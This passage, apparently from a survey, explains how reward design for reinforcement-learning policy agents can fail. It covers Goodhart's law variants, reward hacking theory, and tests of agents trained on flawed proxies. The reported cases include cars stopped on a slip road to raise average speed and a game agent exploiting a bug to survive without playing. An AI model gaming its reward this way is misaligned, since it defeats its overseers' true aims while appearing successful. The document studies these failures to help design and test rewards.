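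In simulation, the planner beat a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez by 16% on the product. Zheng and colleagues then tested the learned taxes on people recruited online, who earned real money. In that test, the learned taxes did about as well as the Saez formula on the product, and better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with less money.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) ran a later version with up to ten workers and compared two rewards. One was the product, and the other was an average of the workers' wellbeing that they called utilitarian, although it weights each worker by the inverse of their income. With four workers, the planner learned similar taxes for both rewards. With ten, the taxes differed, and rates were lower overall under the product. The choice of measure also affected how existing tax systems ranked. On the utilitarian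 measure, the Saez formula always beat a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, but it often lost to that schedule on the product.

### Limits and strict priorities

A hard constraint sets a limit on one aim and lets the agent pursue the other within it. This suits aims with a real threshold, such as a legal budget or the number of hospital beds. The designer doesn't need to weight the two aims against each other, but the limit implies a weighting anyway. The agent will give up almost any amount of the second aim to get just inside the limit, but none to go further.

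Lakshmanan, Guichet and Sciarretta (2025), in *Backcasting Policies in Transport Systems as an Optimal Control Problem*, looked for the cheapest French subsidies for electric cars that would keep car emissions in 2050 to 12.3 million tonnes of CO2. They used a standard optimisation method instead of reinforcement learning, but the effect of the constraint is the same. A constant subsidy of €5,000 per car would meet the target at a cost of €215 billion. The optimised subsidy was zero for the early years and rose towards the end, and it met the target for €196.2 billion. (The paper describes this as a saving of around 30%, but the two totals give 9%.)

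Total emissions between 2022 and 2050 were higher with the cheaper subsidy because the limit applied only to the final year. Lakshmanan and colleagues suggest limiting the total instead. Their objective also counts only the government's spending. In the same model, banning sales of new petrol and diesel cars from the start would cut emissions in 2050 to 0.4 million tonnes without any subsidy, but the objective would not include the cost to drivers.

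Limits can also conflict. If no strategy meets both the emissions target and the budget, the constraints give the agent no basis for choosing which one to miss. Many reinforcement learning programs handle this by replacing the limits with large penalties, which turns the problem back into a weighted sum.

Limits on actions are easier to enforce than limits on results, because the program can block any action that breaks them. In a pandemic version of the AI Economist, for example, simulated US states could change their restrictions at most once every 28 days. This rule gave people some stability without a penalty like D in the Irish study, although the states could still make a large change after the 28 days.

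With a strict priority, the designer ranks the aims, and a lower aim only breaks ties on a higher one. This is reasonable if no amount of the second aim could make up for a loss of the first. But exact ties are rare when aims are measured in euros or tonnes, so the second aim usually has no influence. If the Irish government put adoption first, the agent would spend any sum to gain one more farm, and if it put cost first, the agent would offer as little support as it could. Counting near-ties as ties, for instance all strategies within 2% of the highest number of adopters, gives cost some influence, but someone then has to choose the percentage.

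### Letting people choose from a set of strategies

Designers can also postpone the decision, which is often the best option when there are two aims. Faiud and colleagues trained agents with a range of cost weights and plotted the number of adopters and the cost for each, so a minister could compare complete results before committing to a price.

The amount of training required grows quickly with the number of aims. Trying five relative weights for each additional aim requires five sets of agents for two aims but 625 for five. Few officials could compare 625 strategies, so an analyst would have to shorten the list and would then have much of the influence over the choice. If the agents were trained on weighted sums, the list would also lack compromises like plan B. People can also judge only the results they see, and a chart of adopters and costs doesn't show whether one strategy might produce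 much more electricity than another.

### Inferring weights from past decisions

Another approach is to work out which weights would explain what governments have already done. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, did this in the pandemic version of the AI Economist. Each of 51 agents, for the US states and Washington, D.C., decides how strict its COVID-19 restrictions are, while a federal planner sets direct payments to citizens. All of them maximise a weighted sum:

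F = αH + (1 − α)E

H is a health score based on deaths, and E is an economic score based on output. The researchers rescaled both so that the loosest possible policy gives H = 0 and E = 1, and the strictest gives H = 1 and E = 0. A weight of α = 0.5 therefore gives the full difference in deaths between these two policies the same importance as the full difference in economic score, which is not the same as valuing health and the economy equally in general.

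To find α for each government, Trott and colleagues first simulated its actual policy to get H and E. They assumed that the best achievable combinations of H and E lie on a curve E = (1 − H)ˣ, and chose x so that the curve passed through the simulated result. They then looked for the α that made this result the best point on the curve. For a hypothetical state with H = 0.5 and E = 0.8, x is 0.32 and α is 0.34.

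The method assumes that the government cared about only these two aims, knew what its options would lead to and chose the best one. A state that acted late because it lacked tests will look like one that cared little about deaths. If a state's actual result falls below the straight line between the two extremes, say at H = 0.5 and E = 0.4, no value of α makes it the best choice, as with plan B.

The study's results also suggest that past policy was not optimal. With the inferred weights, the trained agents improved the federal score by 4.7%, which would have been impossible if the real policy had been the best available in the simulator.

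The results depended heavily on the weights. With the inferred weight, the federal planner paid out an average of $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. When the researchers made health four times as important relative to the economy, its payments rose to $4.4 trillion. The inferred weight could easily be off by that much, so it is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend. Trott and colleagues used the inferred weights mainly to compare their agents with real governments. They wrote that anyone designing actual policy should specify the priorities first, with input from representative stakeholders.

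Later work on AI policymaking has mostly focused on better ways to find policies. *Large Legislative Models* (2024), for instance, rewards a policymaker for total social welfare over a whole run instead of for each change in welfare. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) trains a language model to set policy step by step in six macroeconomic models, but neither approach settles what should count as welfare.

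### Who sets the weights

In most of these studies, the modellers set the weights, although they have no mandate to decide what a life or a job is worth and may choose weights that make training easier. Officials have that mandate, but they need the modellers, who understand the formula, to show them the trade-off each weight implies.

In participatory modelling, the people a policy affects help decide what goes into the model and which results matter. Dairy farmers might point out that the Irish reward ignores the size of an installation or the time it takes to apply for a grant. Such points can be more valuable than their views on weights, since no weight can correct for an aim missing from the formula. However, the people who come to workshops may not be typical, and they may disagree. Somebody then has to choose a rule for combining their views, which raises the same problem as combining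 the aims.

### Language models that write the reward

More recently, researchers have used language models to turn a goal stated in ordinary words into a reward. Much of this work concerns ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Its health workers can phone only a small share of these women each week to encourage them to keep listening, so a program called SAHELI chooses whom to call. According to *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a review of the project's first five years, these calls increased listening and led to healthier behaviour.

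The standard reward gives one point for each woman who is listening, whoever she is. If ARMMAN wants to prioritize a particular group, somebody has to rewrite the reward. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used Google's Gemini Pro for this in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*. The language model reads a request, writes several rewards as computer code, and sees which groups would benefit from a calling strategy trained on each. It then picks the best reward and starts another round from it.

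The researchers tested 16 requests in simulation. For each, they wrote a reward to serve as the true reward and set the scale so that random calls scored 0 and a strategy trained on the true reward scored 1. The language model's rewards averaged 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the standard reward.

The average hides some large differences in weights. For a request to favour older women, the researchers' reward made a listener in the oldest group worth 21 times as much as any other. The language model favoured the right group, but one of its first attempts made a listener in that group worth only 1.7 times as much, and an example from after the second round only 1.2 times. For another request, about women who have difficulty with technology, the researchers meant women who use a husband's or relative's phone, while the language model also considered how women had joined the programme. That request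 was ambiguous, so the score partly measures whether the language model guessed what the researchers meant.

Requests that name two groups are harder. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that the earlier system sometimes chose rewards that strongly favoured one group, or that were worse for both groups than another reward it had already written. In their version, the language model only proposes rewards, and a simulator scores each one for each group. The system then selects the reward with the highest sum, product or minimum of these scores, according to a fixed rule the user chooses.

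Verma and colleagues also looked at side effects on women whom the request did not mention. Giving priority to women with low incomes, for example, reduced the benefit to highly educated women. The table shows what happened when the researchers asked each system to avoid such shifts:

| System | Gain for the favoured groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Earlier system, asked in words to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.28 |
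| New system | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| New system, with shifts included in the scores | 15.4% | 0.10 |

Prompting the language model to avoid shifts barely reduced them and eliminated the gain. Measuring the shifts and including them in the rule cut them by about two-thirds. This was again a simulation, and it used some invented data on how women respond to calls, but the result is a good reason to keep the trade-off in an explicit formula that people can inspect.

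Xiong and Tambe's VORTEX keeps ARMMAN's original reward and has a language model add a second term for the new preference. The size of the added term is a weight, so the language model chooses the weight, although Xiong and Tambe describe the method as avoiding the need to specify weights. In their example, one round of changes reduced the main score from 82.4 to 80.7 and raised the share of calls going to a favoured group from 22% to 27.5%. The language model then recommended going further in the same direction, though a health official might have wanted to make that decision.

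Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, instead trained a smaller language model on pairs of rewards, each labelled with the one that better fits a request. Their method matched the earlier system and took much less computation to run. They treat the labels as unreliable because the person or program labelling the pairs has to predict what strategy each reward would produce. They also argue that collecting more labels won't remove the uncertainty, since people disagree about what a request such as "prioritize older individuals" means, and the same person may answer differently on another day.

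If such systems are used to set real priorities, people will also have a reason to exaggerate their requests. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists this kind of strategic feedback as a problem that still needs study.

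## Predicting where optimisation will part the proxy from the aim

A designer can predict some failures of a proxy reward before training an agent. Most of the theory deals with small, idealised problems, so it can't establish whether a proxy will fail in a simulated national car market. But each result depends on stated conditions, and the designer can check whether a simulator comes close to meeting them.

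### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which using a measure to make choices can break its link with the goal. All four can occur when the measure is the share of cars that are electric.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a designer trains 50 agents and keeps the one with the highest electric share. If the share overstates the fall in emissions for some strategies and understates it for others, it probably overstates it for the winner. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests it is the easiest variant to deal with, because a statistician can estimate the likely error and mark high scores down. Both can be right because a correction that works on average still leaves errors in individual cases.

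Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed its link to the aim. Under past Norwegian tax breaks, a higher share of electric cars went with fewer other cars. An agent that makes electric cars almost free may push the share to a level where most buyers already own an electric car, so that further sales replace few petrol cars. The link may have been weakening too slowly to notice in the old data, or it may change abruptly at some point.

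Causal Goodhart happens when the agent's action breaks the correlation between the proxy and the aim. For example, high fuel prices lead people to buy electric cars and to drive their petrol cars less, so in past data a high share of electric cars would coincide with low fuel use per petrol car. An agent that raises the share with purchase subsidies doesn't get this reduction in driving, because the subsidies don't change the fuel price.

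Adversarial Goodhart requires other actors with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. A subsidy for each newly registered electric car could similarly lead dealers to register cars, collect the subsidy and sell them abroad.

The first three variants can occur in a simulator whose households and firms follow fixed rules. The adversarial variant can't, so a subsidy that looks safe in such a simulator may still attract fraud in a real country. The adversarial variant could in principle occur if simulated people learn to serve their own interests, as the workers in the AI Economist do. The trained agent could also be counted as an actor with its own goal, since it pursues the proxy reward. All four variants could then occur in any simulator, but the designer would have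 to correct the agent's reward, not the rules for dealers.

### When noise does little harm

Regressional Goodhart alone does not make a proxy harmful. A simple model writes the measure M as the goal G plus a gap ξ:

M = G + ξ

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, asked what happens to G when someone accepts only options with ever higher M. If the goal and the gap both follow bell curves around zero, the average goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is about:

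m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the gap and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, about 80% of a very high score comes from the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that whenever a is larger than b, the goal keeps rising with the threshold, even though the correlation between M and G among the remaining options falls towards zero. They call this benign Goodhart. A designer who saw only the falling correlation might abandon a proxy that still led to better options.

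The outcome can be much worse if the gap has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous gaps are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that when the gap follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large gaps also tend to coincide with low values of the goal. In one version, the goal averages 1 across all options but only about 0.0025 among those scoring above 20.

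The electric share lies between 0% and 100%, so it can overstate success only by a limited amount, unless the simulator produces impossible values such as negative numbers of cars. A reward is riskier if it has no upper bound or divides by a number that can get close to zero. The designer can run a few thousand random strategies and measure the gap between the proxy and the best available measure of the aim for each one. If a few gaps are many times larger than the rest, the bell-curve result is little reason for confidence.

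### Rising and then falling true reward

In the M = G + ξ model, optimisation means picking from a list of options. Karwowski and colleagues studied how the true reward changes as agents that act repeatedly optimise a proxy harder.

They controlled the strength of optimisation in two ways. The first adds a bonus to the proxy reward for acting randomly. The second makes the agent choose each action with a probability that rises with that action's expected return. In both, a setting α determines how random the agent is, and the optimisation pressure is e^(−α). As the pressure rises from 0 to 1, the agent goes from acting at random to following the best strategy for the proxy.

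Karwowski and colleagues compare two rewards by measuring the angle between them. They describe each strategy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward is a list of the same length, with one number for each action in each state. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the expected return, so a reward can be treated as a direction in the space of strategies. They measure the angle between two rewards after removing anything that can't affect the ranking of strategies, such as a potential-based shaping bonus. At 0°, the two rewards rank all strategies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders.

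The tests covered grid mazes, branching trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. In 19.3% of 30,400 tests, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. The drop tended to be larger when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was wider, and slightly smaller for short-sighted agents (those with a low discount factor). The number of states made no significant difference. The rewards were randomly generated, so 19.3% does not estimate how often a carefully designed policy reward would fail.

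### Why the true reward turns down

In an invented two-dimensional example, a government has €10 million to divide between grants for electric cars and payments for scrapping petrol cars. The proxy reward gives 3 points per million spent on grants and 1 per million spent on scrapping. The true reward gives 1 point per million for grants and 3 for scrapping. The angle between the two reward vectors is 53°.

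| Stage | Grants (€ million) | Scrapping (€ million) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget runs out | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 15 |
| Highest proxy reward | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

At first, the agent moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, spending three euros on grants for each euro on scrapping, and both rewards rise. Once the budget runs out, the agent can raise the proxy only by moving money from scrapping to grants, which lowers the true reward from 15 to 10.

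If the true reward were closer to the proxy, the agent could safely continue. For example, if it gave 4 points per million for grants and 3 for scrapping, the angle between the two rewards would be 18°, and the true reward would keep rising after the budget ran out, from 37.5 to 40.

The set of possible strategies in a real problem has many flat sides like this budget limit, and its corners are strategies that never act at random. Each time the agent reaches another side, it has to change direction. Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward can start to fall only if its angle to the proxy is wider than the angle between the proxy and a line pointing straight out through that side. In the example, the angle between the proxy and that line is 27°, so the true reward can fall if its angle to the proxy is 53° but not if it is 18°. The angle between the proxy and the line shrinks as optimisation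 continues, so a fall becomes more likely.

### When to stop optimising

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping training early. The designer estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and true reward vectors, and stops training when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy reward vector.

In the budget example, the proxy's length is √(3² + 1²), or 3.16. The agent gains 3.16 points per unit of distance before it reaches the budget limit and 1.41 afterwards. If θ is 53°, the threshold is 2.53, so the agent stops at the limit. If θ is 18°, the threshold is 1.0, so it continues. The rule makes the right choice in both cases without requiring the true reward.

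Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the true reward from falling as long as the real angle is no wider than θ. If the gains also shrink steadily during training, the stopping point has the best worst case of any point along the agent's path. If they don't, the agent may stop too soon, but the true reward still won't fall. If the estimate of θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

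The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of problem. The rule is cautious because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

For a policy simulator, estimating the angle θ is probably the hardest part. If the designer can easily compute the true reward, it makes more sense to train on it. The rule is more useful when checking the true reward is possible but expensive, for instance because it requires a panel of experts. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using such checks to improve the proxy whenever the agent reaches the stopping point, then resuming training. The angle describes rewards within one simulator, so it does not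 protect against errors in the simulator itself.

### Proxies that can't be hacked

Ideally, a proxy would never rank two strategies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks one strategy above another while the true reward ranks them the opposite way. Scoring two strategies equally does not make a proxy hackable, even if the true reward distinguishes them.

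A proxy that never scores a worse plan above a better one is easy to find when there are only a few options. Suppose a ministry gives 10 points to a plan that meets its emissions target, 5 to one that gets halfway and 0 to doing nothing. A proxy that gives 1 point for meeting the target and 0 otherwise satisfies this condition.

The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can act at random. A strategy that has a 20% chance of carrying out the full plan and otherwise does nothing has an expected proxy reward of 0.2 and an expected true reward of 2. The halfway plan has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 5, so the random strategy scores higher on the proxy even though its expected true reward is lower.

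Skalse and colleagues prove that a similar problem arises in any task with a finite number of states and actions. If the agent can choose from all strategies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either score every strategy the same or rank them all exactly as the true reward does. Limiting the agent to strategies that score close to the best on the proxy, or that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help, because even these smaller sets contain enough slight variations to turn a tie into a wrong ranking.

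With a finite set of strategies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. (A 2026 correction excludes the case in which the strategies' lists of action frequencies all lie on one line.) A government that chooses among five tax levels for ten years, without randomising, has finitely many strategies. But the theorem only guarantees that such a proxy exists, and the designer may not think of it.

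Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, which the owner values equally. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, even though it omits the third. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. For a reward that adds up separate benefits like this, omissions are safe if the omitted items together matter no more than any single included item. A policy reward that counts cars but omits household budgets, commuting and public spending is unlikely to meet this condition.

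Training can still go well with a proxy that fails this test. The definition counts every reversal, however small, and covers good strategies that an agent is unlikely to find because they score badly on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, based on whether the best strategy for the proxy does worse than a reference strategy.

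Even with a perfect reward, the simulator can cause a similar problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which also contains the correction, considers an agent that has the right reward but learns in an inaccurate model. When the agent can choose from a large range of strategies, some pair will almost always rank in one order in the model and the opposite order in reality. Limiting the agent to a finite set of strategies no longer guarantees that this can be avoided. However, the paper derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead the agent plans, within which a relaxed version of the guarantee holds.

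### Leaving out things that matter

Skalse and colleagues show that reversals are hard to rule out, but they do not show how much damage reversals do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which leaving something out of a reward must eventually make people worse off.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The attributes all draw on a shared resource, so past some point, raising one means lowering another. The agent's reward depends on only some of the attributes. One example is an online content recommender with four equally important attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100.

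The same limit can describe an invented transport ministry that cares equally about clean cars, quiet streets, affordable travel and frequent buses. The proxy reward includes only the first two. Suppose the agent raises those two equally, and lowers the other two equally:

| Stage | Clean cars | Quiet streets | Affordable travel | Frequent buses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
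| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Highest proxy reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first, the trade benefits the ministry, because cleaner cars are easy to achieve and the bus budget has some money to spare. Later, each gain in clean cars is worth less than the resulting losses in affordability and bus service. The total peaks at 20 and ends below where it started, so an agent that stopped halfway would look like a success.

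Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute becomes less valuable or harder to increase as it grows. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result then holds for every learning algorithm that fully optimises the proxy and for every choice of included attributes.

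The second condition is the easiest to change in practice. If the law in this example kept affordability and bus service from falling below 4, the agent could raise clean cars and quiet streets only to 5.8 each. The final total would be 19.7, well above the starting 16, even though the reward would be just as incomplete.

The conclusion also fails if the agent has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, because any gain on the proxy is then a real gain. It can fail too if people regularly update the reward to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided the agent changes the world slowly enough for them to react and doesn't waste resources along the way.

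For each aim missing from the reward, a designer can use the theorem to ask whether it competes with the included aims for money, road space or something else, and how low it could fall. In an epidemic simulator, children's learning competes with infection control if schools close, and it may fall a long way. Omitting noise from petrol cars is less worrying, since replacing those cars with electric ones reduces both exhaust and noise.

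### How the agent learns

These results are mostly about where optimisation could lead. Where a particular agent ends up also depends on how it learns and what it tries first. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* for policy gradient algorithms, such as PPO, which try out actions and make the better ones more likely.

An error in the reward is usually harmless if it concerns an option the agent is very unlikely to choose at the start, because the agent learns little from it. But the starting probability required by Shang and colleagues' guarantee falls exponentially with the length of training, so an error that causes no trouble in a short trial may matter in a longer one.

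Some errors in a proxy reward can even help. Suppose an agent starts out choosing a modest subsidy 60% of the time and a much better one 1% of the time. With an accurate reward, it may settle on the modest subsidy for a long time because it so rarely tries the better one. A proxy that scored the modest subsidy too low would push the agent away from it and could lead to the better option sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that such stalls can last arbitrarily long. Their proofs cover only a single decision made by a simple model with exact updates, but their experiments with language models partly supported the theory. Measures of reward quality that accounted for the harm done by each error usually predicted results after training better than plain ranking accuracy did, though sometimes still poorly.

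An agent's capability matters too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls Goldilocks' law. However little information a proxy may carry about the true reward, some proxy can still improve on present performance if the agent is limited enough. A sufficiently capable agent given such a proxy causes a catastrophe.

### High correlation, wrong winner

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between a proxy and the aim does not imply that the same strategy is best for both, but also that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation. Designers often cite such a correlation to defend a proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three options, where the proxy tracks quality across the two common ones but gives its highest score to the rare third, which is the worst.

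The same can happen with the electric share. Take again the invented country with 100,000 electric cars and 900,000 petrol cars, and suppose the government's aim is to have fewer petrol cars. The table shows the fleet after ten years under six policies:

| Policy | Electric cars (thousands) | Petrol cars (thousands) | Electric share | Fall in petrol cars (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 900 | 10.0% | 0 |
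| Small subsidy | 130 | 875 | 12.9% | 25 |
| Medium subsidy | 160 | 850 | 15.8% | 50 |
| Large subsidy | 200 | 820 | 19.6% | 80 |
| Subsidy and scrapping payments | 220 | 780 | 22.0% | 120 |
| No purchase tax on any car | 400 | 950 | 29.6% | −50 |

The correlation between the electric share and the fall in petrol cars is 0.99 across the first five policies, which are the kind an analyst would normally compare. Of these five, subsidies with scrapping payments do best on both measures. If one run in 50 used the sixth policy and the rest were spread evenly over the other five, the correlation would still be 0.72.

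An agent rewarded for the share would choose the sixth policy, the only one that increases the number of petrol cars. Refusing to reward any share above 22%, the highest among the ordinary policies, would not prevent this kind of failure, because the agent could also reach 22% with a smaller tax cut on all cars, which would add about 161,000 electric cars and 27,000 petrol cars.

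## Testing whether a trained agent has gamed its reward

Theory can show that a proxy reward might fail, but the designer has to test a trained agent to find out whether it has gamed that reward. The designer can score the agent on measures that the reward leaves out, compare it with weaker and stronger agents, watch what it does during a run, or compare it with a reference strategy, which is a known, acceptable way of acting, such as past government practice.

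Much of the evidence on these checks goes back to an experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards and scored the agents on separate true rewards. Several later studies have reused its simulators, sometimes with different results.

### Four simulators and nine flawed rewards

Two of the four simulators concern public policy. In one, an agent controls some of the cars on a busy highway. In the other, the agent acts as a government that tightens or loosens restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the third simulator, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it plays Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river.

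Pan and colleagues sort the errors in their rewards into three kinds. A reward has the wrong weights if it covers the right aims but gives one of them too much or too little importance. It has the wrong concept if it uses a different quantity to represent the aim, such as average speed instead of commute time. Its scope is too narrow if it measures the right thing only in some places or at some times. A city that monitors speeds only on highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets.

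| Simulator | Flaw in the reward | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID-19 | Penalty for harm to health too small | Weights | No |
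| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Concept | Yes |

As the agents got larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four cases. It fell for three of the four proxies with a wrong concept, but for only one of the four with wrong weights. The researchers built these errors on purpose, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real policy rewards fail.

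The reward for the electric-car agent in *SDGym* could have all three kinds of error. Rewarding the share of cars that are electric uses the wrong concept if the aim is to burn less fuel. Counting only cars in Norway makes the scope too narrow if owners sell their old cars abroad. If the designer adds a penalty for public spending, its weight may be wrong.

### Weaker and stronger agents

Pan and colleagues varied an agent's strength mainly by changing the size of its neural network, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times as big as the smallest. Larger agents generally scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed completely once the network reached a certain size. A designer who tested only small agents and extrapolated from the results would have missed this change.

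The researchers also tried three other ways of making agents stronger. In Riverraid, they trained the agent for longer on the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose and then fell, a pattern that Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically. Larger networks had not caused a fall with this reward, so a designer who varied only network size would have judged the reward safe.

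One experiment gave the agent in the traffic simulator finer control over acceleration. Another gave the agent in the COVID-19 simulator better information by testing more of the population. Both changes lowered the true reward, though only slightly in the COVID-19 case, and left the proxy reward about the same. A designer who saw only the proxy scores would not have known that the true reward had fallen.

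The first step for the electric-car agent is longer training, since 100 simulated runs produced only a weak agent. The designer could then try larger networks and more frequent tax changes, training each version several times to separate a real pattern from chance. If stronger agents achieve a higher electric share but save less fuel, the problem is probably the reward.

### Cars that stop to speed up traffic

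In the merging simulator, cars from a slip road join a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which a car goes as fast as it can but brakes when it gets close to the car in front. The agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars and receives the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it.

The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours a high average speed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a version in which this is the only difference, with both rewards including identical terms for acceleration and for the gap between cars.

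This seems harmless because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) confirmed this correlation in this simulator when all the cars drive much as humans do.

Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there. The highway cars no longer had to brake for merging traffic, and they greatly outnumbered the cars on the slip road, so the average speed rose. But the stopped cars never arrived, and they blocked the cars behind them.

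An invented example shows how the two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose 20 cars are on a three-kilometre stretch of highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars drive at 90 km/h and take two minutes each. If it stays put, the other 20 drive at 100 km/h and take 108 seconds each. Staying put raises the average speed from 90 to 95.2 km/h, counting the stopped car as zero.

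The effect on average travel time depends on how long the test lasts. The 20 highway cars save 12 seconds each, or four minutes in total. The stopped car would otherwise have taken two minutes, so the average gets worse only once it has waited more than six minutes. A test that ended after three minutes and counted the wait so far as the stopped car's travel time would give an average of 111 seconds, better than the 120 seconds with merging. The designer would conclude that the agent had improved commutes, even though one driver was still stuck.

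Watching the simulation would reveal the problem at once, and it can also uncover problems that don't show up in the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents generally did well on both. But Pan and colleagues noticed that some agents had found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, so they survived without playing.

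### Restrictions before visible infections

The COVID-19 simulator comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020). The simulator models about 1,000 people hour by hour as they go to work, school, shops and social events, and can infect those they meet. There are five stages of restrictions, from none to the strictest, and the government can move up a stage, move down a stage or stay at the current one. It receives test results and hospital figures, which lag behind and understate the true number of infections.

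In the original version, the agent loses 0.4 points each day times the fraction by which critical cases exceed hospital capacity, and up to 0.1 points a day for restrictions. A day at the strictest stage lowers the reward as much as a day with the hospital 25% over capacity. The reward also includes a small penalty for changing stage, but no term for political consequences. Kompella and colleagues describe their scale for the cost of restrictions as arbitrary and recommend that policymakers use real economic costs instead.

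Pan and colleagues ran the simulator with data from Austin, Texas. Their proxy reward combined infections with the severity of restrictions, and their true reward also included political cost. Liu and colleagues list the weights for this pair of rewards as 10 each for infections and political cost, 0.1 for the level of restrictions and 0.01 for smooth changes. Because the units differ, these weights do not show how important each aim is.

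Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before many people were in intensive care. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. The policy scored very well on the proxy reward but worse than the smaller agents' policy on the true reward, because people might resent strict rules when they saw few signs of danger.

Many health officials would call the early restrictions foresight. A virus is easiest to contain before it spreads widely, and Kompella and colleagues note that the window for stopping an outbreak at little economic cost is very small. A penalty for acting before the public can see the danger is therefore partly a penalty for acting in time. The restrictions could count as a success under the simulator's original reward, which has no political term.

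People who resent a government's restrictions may break them or ignore later ones. The political term adds a penalty to the score but does not model these effects. The simulator gives each person a probability of breaking the rules, but Kompella and colleagues describe no link between this probability and how justified the rules seem. If there is none, unpopular restrictions work as well as popular ones in the simulator, and it cannot be used to test whether early action would backfire.

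The larger agents therefore failed only if public consent was part of the real aim and mattered enough to outweigh their gains. The designer should decide this before testing and report health, economic and political results separately. They can also calculate the political weight at which the verdict changes. For example, if a larger agent gains six points on health and the economy combined but loses two unweighted points on political cost, it is worse only when the political weight is above three. Ministers could then discuss whether that weight is reasonable.

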